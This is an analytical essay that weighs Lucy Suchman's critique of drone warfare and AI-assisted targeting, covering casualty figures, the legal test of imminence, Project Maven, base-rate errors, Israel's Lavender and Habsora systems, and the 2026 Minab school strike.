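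Holder's warning is a good reason to be careful with the transcript, but it barely weakens Suchman's argument. He is criticising how others have read the transcript, and her 2020 article relies on Gregory and Wilcox without quoting the crew. He does not excuse the crew, whose conduct he calls "often reprehensible". If the fault lay in a whole organisation, that fits Suchman's view that sensors, categories, people and procedures identify an enemy together. However, his warning limits what one strike can prove about others. The U.S. Air Force (2010) pointed out that its drone had fired no weapons in Uruzgan. The strike also took place on a recognised battlefield, in support of troops who expected an attack, whereas Suchman's article is chiefly about planned killings in places such as Pakistan.

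### Who died in Pakistan

Suchman reports that air strikes in Pakistan killed 3,341 people from 2004 to 2015: 190 children, 534 civilians, 52 high-profile targets and 2,565 people listed only as "other", who made up more than three-quarters of the total. She thinks these figures call Brennan's claim into question.

Suchman credits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, but her note leads to *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a website by the design studio Pitch Interactive. Reports of a strike usually disagree, so the Bureau records a minimum and a maximum number of deaths. The designers averaged the two for each strike and added a list of high-profile targets from the New America Foundation. Suchman is wrong to write that the children and civilians were "positively identified", because the figure of 190 children is a sum of averages, not a count of children identified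 one by one. The Bureau's *Infographic* (2016) gives a range of 2,499 to 4,001 people killed, including 424 to 966 civilians. Suchman also attributes the strikes to the US and coalition military, but the Bureau's dataset, *US drone strikes in Pakistan*, puts them under the command of the CIA alone.

The meaning of "other" matters more. Popular Science's *Who Are The Casualties Of America's Drone Strikes?* quotes the studio's founder, Wesley Grubbs, who believed that many of the people in this category were civilians. He explained that bodies were often unrecognisable and that the Obama administration counted men of military age as combatants. Singh (2013), in *Troubling Visualization of U.S. Drone Campaign in Pakistan*, thought instead that the category consisted overwhelmingly of legitimate targets, because the press had generally described these people as militants and the website had no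 category for ordinary fighters.

Civilians could make up anywhere from about 22 per cent of the dead, if all 2,565 were fighters, to about 98 per cent, if none were. The higher figure is certainly wrong, because it implies that only 52 of the dead were fighters. In *Only 4% of drone victims in Pakistan named as al Qaeda members* (2014), the Bureau had found names for 704 of at least 2,379 dead, and sources described 295 of those named as members of armed groups. In *Drone War Exposed* (2011), the Bureau had judged that most of the dead were probably low-ranking militants.

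Even a complete list of the names of the dead would not give an error rate for the choice of targets, because it would count the people who died rather than those the CIA had chosen. A child who dies beside a Taliban commander is a victim of the strike, but her death doesn't show that anyone mistook her for a fighter. The figures are still serious as evidence of missing identification. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, leaked CIA records described hundreds of the dead only as Afghan or Pakistani fighters, or as "unknown".

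The comparison with official figures is more informative than the one Suchman makes. In July 2016 the US government announced that its strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants from 2009 to 2015. Airwars' *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives the Bureau's range for the same period as 380 to 801. The government's and the Bureau's minimum figures for the total number of dead were almost the same, so they disagreed mainly about who the dead were. Brennan may have been right about some strikes, but he could not show that drones distinguish well without establishing whom the strikes had killed.

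Five years later the journalist Azmat Khan published evidence from inside the Pentagon. Her team at the *New York Times* analysed more than 1,300 "credibility assessments" covering September 2014 to January 2018, in which the military judged reports that its air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria had killed civilians. In Suchman's summary of the findings, the military repeatedly failed to detect civilians, investigate on the ground, learn from its mistakes or hold anyone accountable. Khan also spent five years visiting bombed sites, and found death rates far above the official ones.

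These are better data than the Pakistan figures because they show how the military checked its own work. If it rarely investigated on the ground, it had little way to discover that it was choosing the wrong people. But Suchman goes too far when she concludes that the trouble is not a lack of information. Failing to notice a family in a building is partly a lack of information, and it can happen even when the target next door is valid. The assessments also began with reports of civilian deaths, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of all strikes went wrong.

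### Does the target have to be an imminent threat?

Suchman's second step needs a test of who is a legitimate target. She requires that the person pose an imminent threat, but this would wrongly protect a soldier asleep in his barracks. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* she goes further than in 2020 and makes the threat part of the principle of distinction, which she says separates civilians from those who "are in combat and pose an imminent threat". Yet a note in her 2020 article quotes the Red Cross's correct statement of the rule, which does not mention imminence.

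American officials encouraged the confusion. The Obama administration justified its strikes outside recognised war zones partly as self-defence against imminent threats. But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that, under the definition in a leaked document, an imminent threat did not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future. This supports Suchman's complaint about the word "imminent".

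"Imminent" was used loosely in Uruzgan too, where the ground commander cited an imminent threat to justify the strike. By one investigator's measurements, the convoy was about five and a half kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw it and about 15 kilometres away when they struck it. The commander thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while a helicopter pilot guessed three hours. Gregory reports that one investigator finally asked, "so what is 'imminent threat' again?"

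The argument about accuracy holds despite this mistake, because it works with any test of legitimacy. The passengers in Uruzgan were civilians taking no part in the fighting, so they were not valid targets under the correct rule either. The mistake does weaken Suchman's suggestion that killing someone is unlawful when there is no evidence that he was planning an attack. In an armed conflict, a Taliban fighter can be a lawful target without any such plan, and some of the 2,565 "others" were probably fighters of this kind. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows the state to kill only as a last resort against an imminent danger to life. Lawyers dispute whether the American war with al-Qaeda extended to everyone whom the drones killed in Pakistan. Where it did not, Suchman's conclusion would stand, but under human rights law rather than the laws of war.

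Her description of the strikes as "indiscriminate" needs a similar correction. Lawyers use that word for attacks that are not directed at any specific military target. The helicopters in Uruzgan attacked three particular vehicles because the commander believed that they held fighters. Under the laws of war, he had to do everything feasible to check, but an honest and reasonable mistake is not a war crime. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and American forces in Afghanistan, gave six officers administrative penalties, reprimanding four and admonishing two. The hard question is how to judge a commander who had not been told that his own headquarters had a lawyer's opinion that there were no grounds for a strike.

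## Whether machine recognition can improve the choice of targets

In Uruzgan, well-founded doubts about the convoy never reached the commander who authorised the strike. The Pentagon hopes that software can find what matters in surveillance data faster than people and with fewer mistakes. In her 2020 article, Suchman concludes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" the problems of the American drone programme. This claim is much stronger than her argument that an accurate weapon does not make its target valid, and it needs separate evidence.

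### From a phone to a target

Drones film vehicles and people, and intelligence agencies collect metadata, which is everything about a communication except its content, such as the numbers a phone has called and the places it has been. Analysts combine these records into a pattern of life, a profile of someone's movements and contacts. To automate some of this work, people choose categories, such as "truck" or "suspected militant", and label thousands of past examples. Engineers then train a model by adjusting it until its output matches the labels as often as possible. When they run the model on new data, it draws a box around an object or gives a person a score. Someone then reviews the result and approves or rejects an attack.

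A taxi driver might often carry an insurgent commander. The driver's phone travels with the commander's, so his pattern of life looks like a bodyguard's. If the labelled examples include bodyguards but no taxi drivers, the model will give him a high score. The reviewer sees the score and a list of meetings that all took place, so nothing in the file looks wrong.

Letitia Long made the official case for such methods in 2013, when she was director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. She compared intelligence work to searching an ocean for something that might or might not be a fish. Analysts know what a tank looks like, but in a war against insurgents they often don't know what they are looking for. "Activity-based intelligence" therefore gathers data on everything that moves and searches it for patterns and connections. Long quoted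 Edwin Tse, a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman, who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". He added that motion is the first sign of activity.

Suchman objects that this reduces activity to movement, and movement to changes between video frames, because those are what a computer can read. When the passengers in Uruzgan stopped to pray at dawn, the movement was three vehicles halting and people getting out, which in itself was neither hostile nor innocent.

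Tse has a point, because civilians can lose their legal protection through their actions. But this applies to acts like planting a bomb, not to driving in convoy at night. Long herself wrote that the method was no "analytic panacea".

### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven to turn the military's enormous store of drone video into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". For the first training set, workers labelled 150,000 images using 38 classes of object. The Pentagon did not say what the classes were, but press coverage mentioned an "ISIS pickup truck". In 2020 Suchman only asked what the phrase meant. Later, in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, she counted it among the 38 classes.

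Google joined the project in late 2017 through a staffing company, and its employees protested when the press reported this in March 2018. Google replied that the work was for "non-offensive uses only", although the objects to be recognised included vehicles, buildings and people. In May, Suchman and other researchers published a letter supporting the employees and arguing that more automation would worsen a drone programme that was already arguably illegal. On 1 June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and six days later it promised not to provide AI for weapons. It dropped that promise from its principles in February 2025.

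The Pentagon continued with other contractors, including the weapons company Anduril and the data-analysis company Palantir. According to *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, the NGA took over Maven in 2022, and Palantir became the main developer of its successor, the Maven Smart System, with a $480 million Army contract. Users can ask the system questions in ordinary language, and it now does far more than label video. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, describes it as a platform for both intelligence and command that helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war against Iran.

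### What engineers can measure

Engineers can test whether a model correctly recognises a pickup truck in a picture. They keep back some of the labelled images, run the model on them and count the mistakes. They can also improve the model. Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, acknowledged that the first algorithms, trained on archived video from the Middle East, had trouble in the trial area because conditions there were different, and his team had to revise them.

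It is harder to test whether the truck belongs to Islamic State, because the answer usually comes from an annotator's judgement or an intelligence file. The model's score then measures how often it agrees with those sources. Engineers call the labels they use to train and test a model "ground truth", and Suchman, following the sociologist Florian Jaton, argues that an algorithm reproduces the ground truth its makers chose. If annotators label every truck carrying armed men as Islamic State, a model that copies them perfectly will also label the village militia's trucks as Islamic State. Someone with informants or captured records could still check a sample of the labels.

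Even correctly recognizing the truck doesn't settle whether soldiers may attack it. It might be carrying fighters to a battle or a fighter's children to hospital. Lawyers and commanders have to decide what the rules allow, and they can't learn that from any set of test images.

In some wars, recognising an object is nearly enough to establish that it is a lawful target. Suchman's essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, mentions Ukrainian drones that can identify and attack 64 types of Russian "military objects" without a human operator. She is sceptical of such systems. But a Russian tank in Ukraine is a military target because of what it is, so once a model has reliably recognised one, little else has to be checked except whether the crew is trying to surrender. Her objection is much stronger when the model has to recognise a person's allegiance.

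### A test that is 99 per cent right

Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, was chairing a Pentagon advisory board when he explained in November 2017 why AI could not simply "figure out terrorism". These algorithms need a great deal of training data, and terrorism, fortunately, is very rare. (Suchman presents another remark from this speech, about people's fear that the military would use their technology "to kill people incorrectly", as a summary of the resistance to Maven. He made it four months before the press reported Google's contract.)

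Rarity also causes a problem that more training data would not remove. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are members of an armed group. A test has 99 per cent sensitivity, so it flags 99 per cent of members, and 99 per cent specificity, so it correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else:

- Members flagged: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- Others flagged: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of flagged people who are members: 99 ÷ 10,098, or just under 1 per cent

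A second check of the same quality would leave about 98 members and 100 others. This is far better, but about half the people flagged would still not be members. The second check would do this well only if its errors were independent of the first test's. A reviewer who looks at the same phone records will tend to repeat the first test's mistakes, as with the taxi driver.

### Work's hypothesis

Work argued for automation again in February 2021 as co-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Suchman (2022) reports in *Imaginaries of omniscience* that he called target misidentification the biggest contributor to mistaken attacks. He hypothesized that AI would reduce misidentification, which was still "to be proven", and considered it a moral imperative to find out whether it would.

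Work cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan, in which misidentification accounted for half the cases where forces hit a non-combatant or a protected site. Suchman omits this evidence when she quotes the passage again in 2025, though it supports her view that choosing the wrong target is a serious problem in its own right. It supports Work's case for AI less well. He added that humans had made every one of these errors, but humans had also been doing the identifying. Three weeks earlier he had made a bolder claim, offering to "guarantee" that AI tools would be right more often than people facing a flood of data.

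Suchman replies that an automated system will reproduce the categories and assumptions of the people who built it. She also notes that the military experiments with linked sensors and weapons in bounded environments, with targets designated in advance. Like the simulators at Camp Pendleton, these experiments can show how fast a system finds those targets, but not whether it would choose the right ones in a war.

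The roboticist Ronald Arkin had given a fuller defence of Work's position in "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010). He argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't have to shoot first to protect themselves and don't feel fear or anger. They could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", fitting new information into a story one already believes, which Arkin thought had contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The drone crew in Uruzgan made the same kind of error when they took the dawn prayer as a sign of the Taliban. A model trained on that crew's judgements would probably repeat the error, but one trained only to count children would keep reporting them however much the pilot complained. Arkin was writing about what might become possible and had no results from combat.

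Suchman's evidence against Work includes Wilke's study of the 2009 air strike in Kunduz. Colonel Georg Klein, the German officer in charge, obtained aircraft by claiming that troops in contact with the enemy faced an imminent threat, although no troops were at the site. The pilots repeatedly questioned the order but bombed the crowd, killing more than 100 people. Suchman concludes that data analytics can only reinforce such troubles, but this is too general. A display of where NATO's own troops were would have contradicted Klein's claim, and a rule requiring the pilots to check it might have stopped the strike. Software is unlikely to correct a prejudice that its makers have put into the labels, but it can show that a claim conflicts with an independent record.

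### Habsora and Lavender

Suchman's essays on Gaza rely on the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence sources for *+972 Magazine*. In November 2023 he reported on Habsora ("the Gospel"), software that uses surveillance data to produce targets faster. One former officer called the result a "mass assassination factory". In an essay for the AI Now Institute in early 2024, Suchman argues that the justification for AI targeting had moved from precision to the speed of destruction. She quotes the Israeli military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, who said the emphasis in bombing Gaza was "on damage and not on accuracy". Hagari was talking about the bombing as a whole, so his remark is weaker evidence about Habsora than the accounts of Abraham's sources.

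Her point about speed exposes a gap in Work's hypothesis, which concerns the rate of error. If software cuts the share of wrong targets from 10 to 5 per cent, and the military uses it to attack ten times as many targets, the military will attack five times as many wrong ones.

In April 2024 Abraham reported on a second system, Lavender, which his sources said scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data matched features of known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It marked some 37,000 people as probable militants. One source said he spent roughly 20 seconds on each, confirming that the person was male, because neither group has women fighters. Abraham reported that officers approved Lavender for general use after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would not have been militants.

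The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Suchman's 2025 essay does not mention the denial. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because, as she points out in Issues in Science and Technology, militaries do not publish the details needed to assess whether these systems are valid.

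Militants are more common in Gaza than in the earlier example, so a smaller share of the people flagged would be wrongly flagged. If 30,000 people out of two million were fighters, the same 99 per cent test would flag 29,700 of them and 19,700 people who were not fighters. If the errors fell evenly on both sexes, a review like the one Abraham's source described, which checked only that the person was male, would remove about half of those errors and leave nearly 10,000 men and boys wrongly flagged.

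### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the naval compound next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It called the strike indiscriminate even though the missile hit its intended target, which makes this case closer to Suchman's use of the term than the helicopter attack in Uruzgan was.

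The building had once been part of the compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary findings of the military's investigation, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. Satellite images showed that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that someone had since painted its walls blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

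Officials told the *Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. The *Times* reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders had done this for "expediency". The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

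A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes further than the findings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for that work reviewed the site. Maven let staff prepare target lists in minutes rather than hours, and some of them expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software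 had caused the strike.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so it remains unclear how much Maven contributed. But the March and September accounts can both be true if people left the wrong entry in the database and the software's speed gave them less time to find it.

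Minab is a very clear case of an accurate weapon hitting an invalid target, but it fits Suchman's distrust of military categories less well, because the error came from an old record rather than from how the military defined a school. The military had the correction in another database, and a program that compared the two databases, or compared the target list with recent satellite images, could have found the error. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that looks for such inconsistencies. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence. These changes may prevent another strike like Minab, provided that commanders in a hurry don't bypass the new warnings as they did the old ones.
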